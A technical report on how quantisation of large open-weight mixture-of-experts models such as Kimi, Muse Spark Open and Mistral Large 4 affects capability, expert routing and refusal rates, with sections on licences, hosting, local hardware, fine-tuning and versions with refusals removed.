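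Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, in November 2025. It has about a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active, and its experts are in INT4 rather than MXFP4. Reasoning models write very long answers, and Moonshot reports in the model card that rounding the weights after training often made such models substantially worse. This is plausibly because each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can affect thousands of later tokens. To avoid this loss, Moonshot used quantisation-aware training during post-training, and it reports all the benchmark results on the card in INT4. The checkpoint takes up about 594 GB, compared with 2,000 GB for a trillion weights at 16 bits.

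The card thus has the right format for its capability results, which cover reasoning, programming, web search and general knowledge, but it has no safety results. A developer can disclose exactly how it tested a quantised model and still report nothing about refusals, either because it did not test for them or because it did not publish the figures.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company also released a technical report and some of its own serving software, including a library for communication between the processors that hold different experts. According to Tom's Hardware, about 104 billion of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights are active, and Moonshot distributes the model in MXFP4. The weights take up roughly 1,500 GB in that format, compared with 5,600 GB in BF16. A 16-bit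 copy would be impractical for almost everyone, so there is less reason to publish one, but without it researchers lack a reference for comparison.

### Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4

The US company Meta and the French company Mistral each released a very large MoE model in October 2026. Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Mistral had offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own servers since 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

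The open weights of Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 both differ from those of earlier hosted versions. According to PyTorch's post, Muse Spark Open builds on the Muse Spark model that Meta released in August, with additional safety training. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks after the preview, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. Tests of the hosted models from August or early October were therefore run on different weights from the open releases, regardless of the number format.

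Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights. News reports give the number active per token as either 49 or 52 billion, and KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) explains that the higher figure includes the embeddings and the output head. Each token passes through four of 128 experts and one shared expert, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral also published an NVFP4 copy for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. The copy is about 610 GB, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, which works out at 4.6 bits per weight. It runs on four data-centre processors, while the standard version requires eight.

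Unlike Qwen, Mistral gives refusal figures in its announcement. The released model declined 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, averaged over the relevant prompts from three public test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The preview declined about 95%. Mistral's chart also includes four competitors:

| Model | Refusal of malicious cyber requests |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
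| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

These are the developer's own measurements, and they cover only cyber requests. The chart compares two stages of Large 4's training but not its two formats, and the caption lists the test sets but not the number format. If Mistral tested the standard version, someone running the NVFP4 copy on four processors is relying on results from different weights. Differences between the competitors don't show the effect of quantisation either. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both come with 4-bit experts, yet one declined 94% of the requests and the other 51%. The companies' safety tuning is a more likely explanation for a gap that large.

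Mistral has been more open about how lower precision affects capability. On Hugging Face, it recommends the FP8 version of Mistral Small 4, a 119-billion-weight MoE model, for the best accuracy, and warns users of the NVFP4 version to expect lower performance on long inputs. For the 675-billion-weight Mistral Large 3, it recommends FP8 for fine-tuning because FP8 can be more precise than NVFP4. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* adds that the NVFP4 copy will probably be slightly worse on images, since the calibration samples were mainly text. These warnings are more specific than a statement like "nearly identical" because they identify tasks on which a 4-bit copy may do worse. However, they include no measurements and do not cover refusals.

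The format in which a model is published also affects how soon users get later updates. Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, and KIberblick reports that the company plans to strengthen its safeguards over the coming months. People who use a community conversion will get these improvements only after someone has converted the new weights.

Such conversions appear quickly. Lautier describes versions of Large 4 from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for fine-tuning and quantising models. The 2-bit versions are 302 to 378 GB, and the 1-bit version is 233 GB. The 1-bit label again understates the average, which is about 1.8 bits per weight. Lautier notes that no one has published measurements of how much quality these versions lose.

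Meta, like Mistral, does not give the number format used for its safety results, in this case for Muse Spark Open. Many users will run a converted copy such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, whose instructions use a 4-bit version as the example. The copy's tags indicate that Unsloth calibrated the rounding with an importance matrix.

### What the licences allow

A model's licence determines who may convert it, publish the result and sell access to it. The MIT licence, the shortest of the common ones, lets people use, change, redistribute and sell the material as long as they include the copyright notice and the licence text. DeepSeek-V3's weights originally had a separate licence that restricted harmful uses, but DeepSeek switched to MIT with the updated version of March 2025. According to Financial Express, DeepSeek's terms, unlike Meta's, let a cloud company host the models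 and charge for access whatever its revenue.

Apache 2.0, the licence of gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, is similarly permissive but more detailed. It grants users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents, and withdraws it from anyone who sues claiming that the material infringes a patent. It also requires people who redistribute modified files to mark them as changed, so anyone who publishes a 4-bit conversion of an Apache-licensed model must disclose that they altered it. Neither Apache 2.0 nor MIT requires them to test the conversion or report the effects of the rounding.

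Qwen has moved away from these terms for some models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is released under the company's own Qwen Community License 1.0, so uses permitted for Qwen3-Next are not automatically permitted for the newer model. Converted copies can carry an additional licence. Nvidia's NVFP4 copy is subject to the NVIDIA Open Model License, and its card also lists the Qwen licence.

Meta, Moonshot and Mistral all place conditions on companies that sell access to their models, but they differ on which companies are covered. Meta's Muse Model License sets a threshold of $20 million in gross revenue over the previous 12 months, counting a business and its affiliates together, according to Financial Express. A business above the threshold must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement if it offers the model, or outputs derived from it, through an API (an interface through which other programs send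 requests) or as a hosted service. Developers may use Muse Spark Open to train other models, including smaller ones that imitate it.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also has a $20 million threshold, based on the revenue of the whole corporate group. According to KIberblick, very large products must also display the model's name. Kimi K2 Thinking had a looser licence, a modified MIT licence whose only extra condition was a similar display requirement for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

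The Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, another modified MIT licence, requires any company that offers the model as a service to obtain a commercial licence, regardless of its revenue. According to KIberblick's summary, a company does this when outsiders can access the model through an API or a hosted endpoint and have substantial control over its inputs, settings or training data. Internal use is free, as is selling software in which the model performs a fixed function. The licence doesn't specify when customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", so it is unclear whether products that let them type almost any prompt require a commercial licence.

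An independent start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue could sell API access to DeepSeek's models without asking anyone. It would also be below the thresholds for Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3, but it would need a licence from Mistral to host Large 4. If a group with $50 million in revenue bought the start-up, the start-up would also need agreements with Meta and Moonshot to host their models. Converting the weights to another format would not change these requirements, because a quantised copy is still a version of the licensed model. Unsloth's GGUF files of Muse Spark Open therefore carry Meta's licence.

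### Formats, test results and licences compared

The table lists the size of the weights as distributed, where known. "Format tested" refers to the developer's published results, except in the row for Nvidia's conversion.

| Model | Published formats | Format tested | Safety results for the released format | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | BF16; official FP8 | BF16, including the scores on the FP8 card | None on the FP8 card | Apache 2.0 |
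| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | BF16, 360 GB; official FP8, 186 GB | FP8 described as "nearly identical" to the original | Qwen's claim about FP8 refers only to performance metrics | Qwen Community License 1.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Nvidia's conversion | NVFP4 | FP8 and NVFP4 | None among the nine benchmarks | NVIDIA Open Model License; Qwen Community License 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | FP8, with a script for conversion to BF16 | Model trained in FP8 | No refusal rates in the technical report | DeepSeek's own; MIT from March 2025 |
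| gpt-oss-120b | MXFP4 experts, 65 GB | MXFP4 | Refusal and jailbreak tests | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | INT4 experts, 594 GB | INT4 | None on the card | Modified MIT |
| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit version, 493 GB | Not given in the announcement | Met Meta's release thresholds, format not given | Muse Model License |
| Mistral Large 4 | Standard version; NVFP4, 610 GB | Not given with the refusal results | 96.6% refusal of malicious cyber requests, format not given | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License |

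## What downstream users can do with the published weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them, convert them to a smaller format, host them for other people, train them further or remove the model's refusals. Most of these steps can change the weights after the developer has finished testing, so the model people use may differ from the one the developer published.

### Running the weights locally

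The 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open is 493 GB. A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory would have only 19 GB left for the attention cache and the operating system, and Meta's example uses two of these machines. Apple sells the 512 GB configuration from $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026), so a pair starts at about $44,600. Four machines with 256 GB each provide the same total memory for roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026).

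Memory makes up most of the price. TechRadar calculates that the upgrade from 96 GB to 512 GB costs about $37 per gigabyte, nearly four times as much as in 2025. An 8-bit version of Muse Spark Open would need at least 323 GB more than the 4-bit one, or about $12,000 of memory at that rate. It would still fit on two machines in theory, but they would have to read nearly twice as much data for each token, so they would generate text at little more than half the speed.

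Intel is preparing data-centre hardware for the same purpose. IT-Online's *Intel throws support behind Meta's Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports the company's claim that four of its upcoming D-series cards can host a model of this size. The standard card has 160 GB of memory, so four would have 640 GB, which is enough for the 4-bit version but not for an 8-bit one, though Intel also plans cards with up to 480 GB.

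Fitting the model into memory doesn't guarantee a useful speed. An analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies ran Kimi K2 Thinking, with its INT4 experts, on four older Mac Studios worth about $39,600. The analyst's write-up, *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, reports 5 tokens per second over a standard connection and 25 over one that lets each machine read the others' memory directly. The analyst concluded that buying the machines just to run this model made no financial sense, because tokens from a hosting company are cheaper. People who run such models at home or in an office therefore usually need another reason, such as privacy or control over the software.

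Smaller MoE models can run on much cheaper hardware. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8* runs a 180-billion-weight model on a computer that cost about €5,000 second-hand. The computer has two graphics processors with 64 GB of memory each, and the model generates about 61 tokens per second. To make the model fit, the project rounds the experts' weights to about 6 bits each and moves the model's large lookup table into the computer's ordinary memory. The processors have no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the software converts the weights as it runs.

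Long prompts are harder because a model has to process the whole prompt before it produces its first new token, and this depends more on computing power than on memory. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* describes tests on a Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory, which could hold DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only in a 2-bit version. The longest prompts took 10 to 25 minutes on the Mac and under five on a pair of Nvidia desktop machines with better-optimised software. For another model, GLM 5.3 Flash, switching to faster software and a matching 4-bit conversion tripled the Mac's average generation speed.

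The largest releases remain too expensive for nearly all individuals to run. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB as published, according to a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, and a smaller conversion that keeps all the experts takes up 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per weight. The post describes a demonstration on four Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, which together now cost at least $89,000. The 16-bit version of Muse Spark Open, at 1,632 GB, would also need four of these machines. Someone who can afford only the hardware for the 4-bit version therefore cannot run the 16-bit one to check whether it declines the same requests.

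### Rounding weights that are already rounded

Users who need a smaller model often start from an official FP8 release instead of the 16-bit weights. The FP6-INT8 version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was made this way. Its page lists a typical rounding error of 2.44% for the experts, but this is measured against Alibaba's FP8 weights, which already differ from the BF16 originals.

In the Motif 3 conversion, rounding from BF16 to FP8 caused a typical error of 2.65%, and the figure should be similar for other models because it depends mainly on the format. If this error is independent of the 2.44% error from then rounding to 6 bits, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, giving √(2.65² + 2.44²) ≈ 3.6%. Rounding the BF16 weights directly to 6 bits would probably have given an error of about 2.4%. A much smaller second error barely changes the total. For example, errors of 2.65%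 and 0.6% combine to 2.7%.

Rounding a weight to FP8 before converting it to 4-bit can change the result. Suppose the weight is 0.0347, the FP8 scale is 0.002, and the 4-bit grid has steps of 0.01. Rounding directly to the 4-bit grid gives 0.03, an error of 0.0047. Rounding to FP8 first gives 0.036, which then rounds to 0.04, an error of 0.0053. For other weights the two errors partly cancel, but on average the extra rounding makes the result worse.

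DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking have no public 16-bit original, so every smaller version of them starts from 8-bit or 4-bit weights. The initial rounding to 8 or 4 bits harms these models less than it harms Qwen, because they were trained with it. But making a smaller version rounds the weights a second time, in a way the developers did not test.

### Faults in the serving software

A correct checkpoint can produce wrong answers if the program that runs it uses the wrong formula. This happened with vLLM, which produced incoherent text when running any FP8 checkpoint of MiniMax-M3. Two separate parts of vLLM needed correction. With a corrected program, *MiniMax-M3-FP8 (per-tensor static, experts-quantized)* solved 77 of 300 programming tasks within three attempts, as many as the official 8-bit version, according to its maker's internal test.

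Motif 3 had more extensive problems. The July 2026 preview release produced incoherent text when users ran it with the standard Hugging Face software, even in 16 bits, before quantisation. 0ppxnhximxr concluded in *Motif-3-Beta-FP8* that the published code and weights probably came from different revisions of the model. One fault crashed the program on any input. Two others gave no error message: the program ignored a setting that limits how far back some layers look in the text, and by default it applied the first expert's activation coefficients to all 384 experts in a layer.

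0ppxnhximxr ran the 16-bit and FP8 versions on the same text and measured the average loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct next token. The 16-bit version scored 20.06 and the FP8 version 20.95, both much worse than the score of about 12 expected from guessing at random among 200,000 possible tokens. Since the original 16-bit version was also broken, rounding to FP8 wasn't the main fault, though someone who tested only the FP8 version might have blamed it. With both versions broken, the comparison couldn't show how much harm the rounding did.

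Incoherent text is easy to notice, but a fault like the ignored setting might affect only long conversations, and a model could still write fluently while following its safety tuning less reliably. Neither page includes a test for this.

### The same model name at different hosts

Many people send requests to a company that hosts the weights instead of downloading them. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) lists seven platforms that offer Muse Spark Open through an API. The host chooses the checkpoint, the serving software, the precision of the attention cache and any additional filters, but customers may see only the model's name.

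A checkpoint's name doesn't always tell users what precision the model runs at. NVIDIA published an NVFP4 version of its 550-billion-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra that runs on both its Blackwell processors and the older Hopper ones. On Blackwell, the program rounds both the weights and the activations to 4 bits. Hopper processors cannot multiply 4-bit numbers directly, so the program keeps the activations in 16 bits. Two hosts can therefore load identical files and compute different results. According to 0ppxnhximxr, Motif Technologies' own serving package rounds the 16-bit weights of Motif 3 to FP8 each time it starts, so a customer who asks which file the host downloaded would be told BF16 even though the model is running with FP8 weights.

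Customers can test for such differences by comparing a host's answers with those from a trusted copy, but they can't just check for identical text, because models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8* reports that even with this randomness turned off, repeated runs sometimes diverged when two tokens were almost equally likely.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for whether a host is running the published model. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the weights, and collects several answers to each. The test measures how similar the answers are within each group and between the groups. If the host runs the same model, its answers should resemble the reference answers about as much as answers from the same source resemble each other. A difference larger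 than chance would explain indicates that the host has changed something.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" describes how users can check a hosted model by comparing its answers with those from the published weights. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the paper's best test detected a range of deliberate changes, including quantisation, with a median success rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, the test found that 11 of 31 commercial offerings of four Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published. These were dense models, so the result doesn't show how often hosts alter large MoE models. The test cannot distinguish quantisation from fine-tuning, a software fault or a hidden watermark.

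Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier, published in September 2025, is a more practical check on an MoE model. It sends requests that may require a tool call (a structured instruction to run another program) to services that host Kimi K2. In one early round of 2,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 522 tool calls, all in the correct format. Most outside hosts came close, but the lowest made fewer than 100. A customer using that host for automated work would have had a much less capable model under the same name.

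Rounding was probably not the main cause of the largest gaps. Moonshot advised hosts about software versions and the format of tool calls, which suggests that many of the problems were faults like those in MiniMax-M3 and Motif 3. Neither study measured refusals, but both show that a developer's test results don't automatically apply to every service that uses the model's name, and the same is true of refusal rates.

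### Fine-tuning a low-precision release

Fine-tuning makes many small updates to each weight, and rounding the weight to 4 bits after every update would lose most of them. DeepSeek-V3's developers avoided the same problem in training by keeping a higher-precision master copy of the weights. Users of a 4-bit release usually expand the weights to 16 bits so that small updates can add up, fine-tune them, and round them back to 4 bits at the end.

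Training all the weights takes far more memory than running the model. A common training method requires about 16 bytes per weight, because the program also stores a correction for each weight, a more precise master copy and two running averages. For Muse Spark Open, that comes to about 13 TB, or 13 times the memory of the two Mac Studios. Many users save most of this memory by freezing the original weights and training small additional matrices alongside them. If they later merge these matrices into the weights and round the result to 4 bits, the rounding can erase small changes. For example, a scaled weight that training moved from 4 to 4.3 returns to 4, because the next value MXFP4 can represent is 6.

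Nvidia described one solution in *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* (2025), a guide that uses OpenAI's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The procedure has four steps:

1. Expand the MXFP4 weights to BF16.
2. Fine-tune the model in BF16 on the new task.
3. Continue training at a lower learning rate (with smaller changes per step) while simulating the rounding to 4 bits.
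4. Round the weights and save them in MXFP4.

Nvidia tried this on two tasks, reasoning in languages other than English and reducing over-refusal. For over-refusal, it used examples from Amazon's FalseReject dataset of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The original model passed 16% of the tests on one task and 30% on the other, and the fine-tuned 4-bit model passed 98% on both. Skipping the second step and starting directly with simulated rounding gave worse results.

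The over-refusal result shows that a user can greatly change how often a 4-bit MoE model declines requests and keep the change after rounding. It doesn't show that the model became better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, because a model that answered everything would also do well on harmless prompts.

### Versions with the refusals removed

Some users deliberately remove a model's refusals and upload the result. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, say that this requires little expertise or money. They put the number of such models on Hugging Face in the thousands, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, but don't explain how they counted.

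A systematic count in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories of models with modified safety behaviour. In tests, 20 modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. More than half of the repositories used GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, and 4-bit versions were common. There must be fewer distinct models than repositories, since people often upload the same model in several formats.

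When these variants are available, small changes in behaviour from rounding add little to deliberate misuse. Suppose an official model complies with 4% of harmful requests and its 4-bit version with 7%. Someone determined to get harmful answers gains little from the extra three points, because they can download a variant that complies with most requests. Their access to harmful answers depends far more on the developer's decision to publish the weights than on the number format.

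The same three points matter more for people who never intended to weaken the model. A school or small company may install a 4-bit version because it fits on its hardware, and expect it to decline the requests that the developer's model card says it declines. Over 10,000 harmful requests, the rise from 4% to 7% would mean 300 more harmful answers. An increase in over-refusal would also make the model less useful to these users, who would not know that the conversion was the cause.

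## What lower precision does to capability and expert routing

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits usually has little effect on standard test scores. Rounding them to 4 bits lowers scores more, especially in mathematics and other tasks that require long written answers. Even when the score stays the same, a quantised model may answer many individual questions differently, and an MoE model may also route tokens to different experts. Most of the evidence comes from dense models, and few studies cover MoE models with more than 100 billion weights.

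### Four measures of the difference

Benchmark accuracy shows only the net effect of rounding. Suppose the original model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The quantised version gets 40 of those wrong, corrects 40 of the original's errors, and gives a different wrong answer on 30 other questions. Both versions score 80%, but 110 answers differ. Finding these differences, called decision flips, requires comparing the two models question by question.

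Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Measuring it requires no test questions or grading, but it uses only the probability of the token that came next in the text.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares all the probabilities. Both models read the same text. At each position *t*, the original gives every possible next token *v* a probability *pₜ*(*v*), and the quantised model gives it *qₜ*(*v*). Over *T* positions, the mean divergence is

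KL = (1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *pₜ*(*v*) ln(*pₜ*(*v*) / *qₜ*(*v*))

The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the quantised model gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The divergence at this position is 0.023, and the most probable token stays the same. At another position, probabilities of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.19 become 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19. The divergence there is only 0.0002, but the most probable token changes. This is a token flip, a decision flip for a single token.

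*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared token flips with KL divergence in 802 altered copies of 19 dense models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The number of flips grew roughly with the square root of the divergence. A small error shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, while the divergence grows with the square of the error. Cutting the divergence to a quarter therefore only about halves the flips. In 4-bit Gemma 3 models, quantisation-aware training reduced the divergence to 29–57% of the value for ordinary rounding, but reduced the flips only to 55–77%.

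Felicio recommends a different measure, total variation, for comparing results from different texts. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which gives 0.10 and 0.01 in the two examples above. The rate of token flips was typically about 1.05 times the total variation. When Felicio compared pairs of results from different models and texts, KL divergence ranked the copy with more flips as the closer one in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation.

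Flips and divergence don't measure whether the changed answers are worse. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B with two methods, both of which delete weights, and they produced the same divergence and nearly the same number of flips. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, one version lost 33.3 percentage points and the other gained 4.8.

### Two measurements of the same FP8 checkpoint

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model with an official FP8 copy. *Qwen3.8-27B · INT8 W8A16 · BF16 MTP*, the page of a community conversion, reports a mean KL divergence of 0.0044 between the official FP8 copy and the BF16 original. The most probable token was the same at 98.5% of 4,563 positions. chriswritescode, who published another conversion, tested the same official copy at 278,392 positions and found a divergence of 0.0134, three times as high, and 96.1% agreement, which means the most probable token differed 2.6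 times as often.

One reason is the choice of text. About 90% of the positions in the smaller test came from a single document, Qwen's model card. chriswritescode used 136 passages of several kinds, and the divergence ranged from 0.004 on scientific and multilingual text to 0.025 on literary text. A small error barely changes the next token's probability when that token is almost certain, but a novel usually allows many plausible continuations. The divergence also fell within the model card, from 0.0165 over the first 511 positions to about 0.0004 over the last 511, so a shorter extract would have given a much higher average.

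The two tests also used different hardware. The smaller one ran on RTX 3090 graphics cards, which cannot multiply FP8 numbers directly, so the program converted the weights back to BF16 and left the activations unrounded. That test therefore measured only the error in the stored weights. The other test, by chriswritescode, used a newer card with FP8 circuits, and the program probably rounded the activations too.

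Results from the same set-up are much more consistent. chriswritescode's figure was within 2% of the one another user had published for the same passages. Comparing conversions within one test is therefore safer than comparing them across tests. In the smaller test, an INT8 conversion (8-bit whole numbers) with one scale per 128 weights had a divergence of 0.0009, a fifth of the official FP8 copy's, though its files were only 2% larger. In chriswritescode's test, an MXFP8 conversion had a divergence of 0.0085, compared with 0.0134 for the official copy. Checkpoints with the same number of bits can thus differ considerably in how closely they follow the original.

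### Capability at 8 and 4 bits

In the largest comparison, Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Meta's dense Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises the results. Rounding both weights and activations to FP8 had no effect distinguishable from measurement noise. Rounding both to INT8 lowered scores by 1 to 3%, and INT4 weights with 16-bit activations often came close to the 8-bit versions. INT8 may do worse here than in the Qwen3.8-27B test because that test rounded only the weights, and activations contain more outliers than weights.

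*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reaches similar conclusions for mid-size models. The 8-bit versions of five models stayed within 0.77 points of BF16 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In three models, INT4 lowered MMLU scores by 0.43 to 1.43 points, but lowered GSM8K scores by up to about 4 points.

NVFP4 also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score more on maths than on general knowledge. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a fall from 85.8% to 82.0% on GSM8K and from 57.7% to 56.4% on MMLU, where the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. It concludes that a small loss on a knowledge test is not enough reason to approve a 4-bit checkpoint for maths or code, though it compares only one pair of checkpoints on 200 questions per test.

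Lower precision can reduce a model's scores on maths problems much more than its scores on multiple-choice tests. In many multiple-choice tests, the evaluator only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, whereas a maths problem requires a written answer, in which early mistakes carry forward. *Value-and-Structure Alignment for Routing-Consistent Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both kinds of task for two MoE models, Solar-Open-100B (102 billion weights) and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. Each score in the table is an average over several benchmarks.

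| Model and format | Perplexity | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-Open-100B, original | 6.06 | 73.6 | 76.9 |
| Solar-Open-100B, 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 7.12 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Solar-Open-100B, NVFP4 weights and activations | 7.22 | 61.8 | 75.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, original | 10.36 | 73.6 | 70.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, NVFP4 weights and activations | 10.79 | 69.1 | 70.0 |

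The two 4-bit versions of Solar have nearly the same perplexity and multiple-choice scores, but the NVFP4 version is more than 10 points worse on written answers. Rounding the activations is a likely cause, although the weight formats may also differ. Checking only perplexity and multiple choice would have missed nearly all of this loss.

The mismatch between perplexity and generated answers is even larger at 2 bits. Chen and colleagues, whose ProQuant method quantises MoE models after training, compared several ways of reducing the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B to an average of 2 bits per weight. The model quantised with GEMQ had the best perplexity, 8.22 against 7.26 for the original, but its score on the competition problems of MATH-500 was 18.2%, down from 95.4%. The GPTQ version had a worse perplexity of 9.83 but still solved 76% of the problems. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that evaluations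 of quantised MoE models should include generated answers.

For code, *Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* (2025) tested INT8 versions of two models with 1 and 7 billion weights. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, the smaller model's score fell from 70.7% to 66.5% when it answered without reasoning first, but rose from 67.1% to 70.1% when it could decide for itself whether to reason. It solved seven fewer problems in the first mode and five more in the second, which looks more like individual answers flipping between right and wrong than a consistent loss. Reducing the weights to 4 bits while keeping 8-bit activations lowered the scores substantially, though extra steps to reduce outliers recovered some of the loss.

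Evidence on official FP8 copies of large MoE models is mixed. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) tested models on multi-step agentic tasks. The FP8 copy of Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model with 235 billion weights, scored about the same as the full-precision version. Meta's FP8 copy of Llama 4 Maverick, also an MoE model, scored lower than its original, while the FP8 copy of the dense Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than its own. There is no obvious reason for rounding to improve scores, so differences in hardware or serving software may have contributed to the results.

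Lower precision can harm performance in less-used languages more than in English. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on 55 language pairs, in formats that included 4 and 2 bits. The larger models kept most of their ability, but those with fewer than 10 billion weights deteriorated, especially in languages with little training data. In some cases, they could no longer translate these languages into English. An 8-bit version of a larger model may not have this problem. In chriswritescode's FP8 test, the multilingual passages were among those with the lowest divergence.

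There is much less evidence on long inputs. In the smaller Qwen3.8-27B test, the divergence did not build up over a 4,096-token document, but that is less than 2% of the 262,144 tokens the model accepts. The test also did not round the attention cache, which grows with input length. It therefore does not show whether Mistral's warning about NVFP4 and long inputs applies to other models or formats.

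### How rounding changes the choice of experts

In an MoE model, rounding can also change which experts process a token, even if the router itself stays in 16 bits.

Felicio measured how often quantisation changes expert selection in two small MoE models, OLMoE-1B-7B, with 64 experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 128. Both select eight experts per token. Rounding the weights to 4 bits while leaving the routers in BF16 changed the set of selected experts in 40 to 57% of all combinations of layer and token position. In a model with 48 MoE layers, the set would change in 19 to 27 layers for a typical token.

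The experts change so often because the router often scores the eighth and ninth experts so closely that a small error can reverse their order. The typical gap between their scores was 0.05 to 0.08, and it was below 0.1 in 62 to 79% of decisions. With a gap of 0.05, the formula for gating weights would give the eighth expert only about 5% more weight than the ninth.

To find out how much these changes affect the model's predictions, Felicio ran each quantised model twice on the same text:

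1. In the first run, the routers worked normally and selected experts from the slightly altered inputs. Felicio counted the token flips relative to the original model.
2. In the second run, Felicio replaced every router's scores with those from the original model. Each token then went to its original experts with its original gating weights, but the experts themselves were still rounded.
3. The difference in flips between the two runs is the part due to routing.

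If the normal run had 100 token flips and the run with the original routing had 90, routing would account for 10% of the flips. The measured share was 7 to 15% at 4 bits and 48 to 66% at 8 bits. Although the 4-bit models often selected different experts, most of their token flips would have occurred even with the original routing.

A plausible explanation is that most swaps involve the lowest-ranked of the eight experts. Its gating weight cannot exceed one eighth, and its replacement has a similar score. 4-bit rounding also distorts the output of every expert that is not swapped. This distortion is much smaller at 8 bits, so routing accounts for a larger share of a smaller total. For example, if a 4-bit model has 100 flips, 10 of them from routing, and an 8-bit model has 10 flips, 6 of them from routing, the share from routing rises from 10% to 60% even though the number falls from 10 to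 6.

Felicio cautions that near-ties may inflate the 8-bit figure. BF16 can represent only certain values. Between 8 and 16, for example, these are 0.0625 apart, about the same as the typical gap between the eighth and ninth experts' scores. Two experts can therefore receive exactly the same score, and a tiny change then decides between them. Some of the flips attributed to routing at 8 bits may come from these ties in the 16-bit router.

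The results also don't apply directly to official FP8 releases. Felicio's 8-bit versions used evenly spaced values, unlike FP8, and attempts to test FP8 on three dense models produced invalid numbers in 10 of 12 runs. Felicio added the MoE analysis after the main study and did not test larger MoE models or models with quantised routers.

### Keeping the original routing

Calibrated methods usually adjust the rounded weights so that each part of the network produces nearly the same output as before. A small average error can still move a token to a different expert. Park and colleagues address this with VSRAQ, or value-and-structure routing alignment for quantisation, which adds a penalty for changes in routing:

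total loss = output error + λ × routing error

The number λ sets the weight of the routing error. One part of this error measures how far the scores of the originally selected experts have moved. Another part penalises changes in the order of those experts and in the gap between the last selected expert and the first one left out. Suppose these two have scores of 1.00 and 0.90 in the original model and 1.02 and 0.98 after rounding. Neither score has moved much, but the gap has shrunk from 0.10 to 0.04, so a further small error could swap them. The method penalises the smaller gap even though the selected experts are unchanged.

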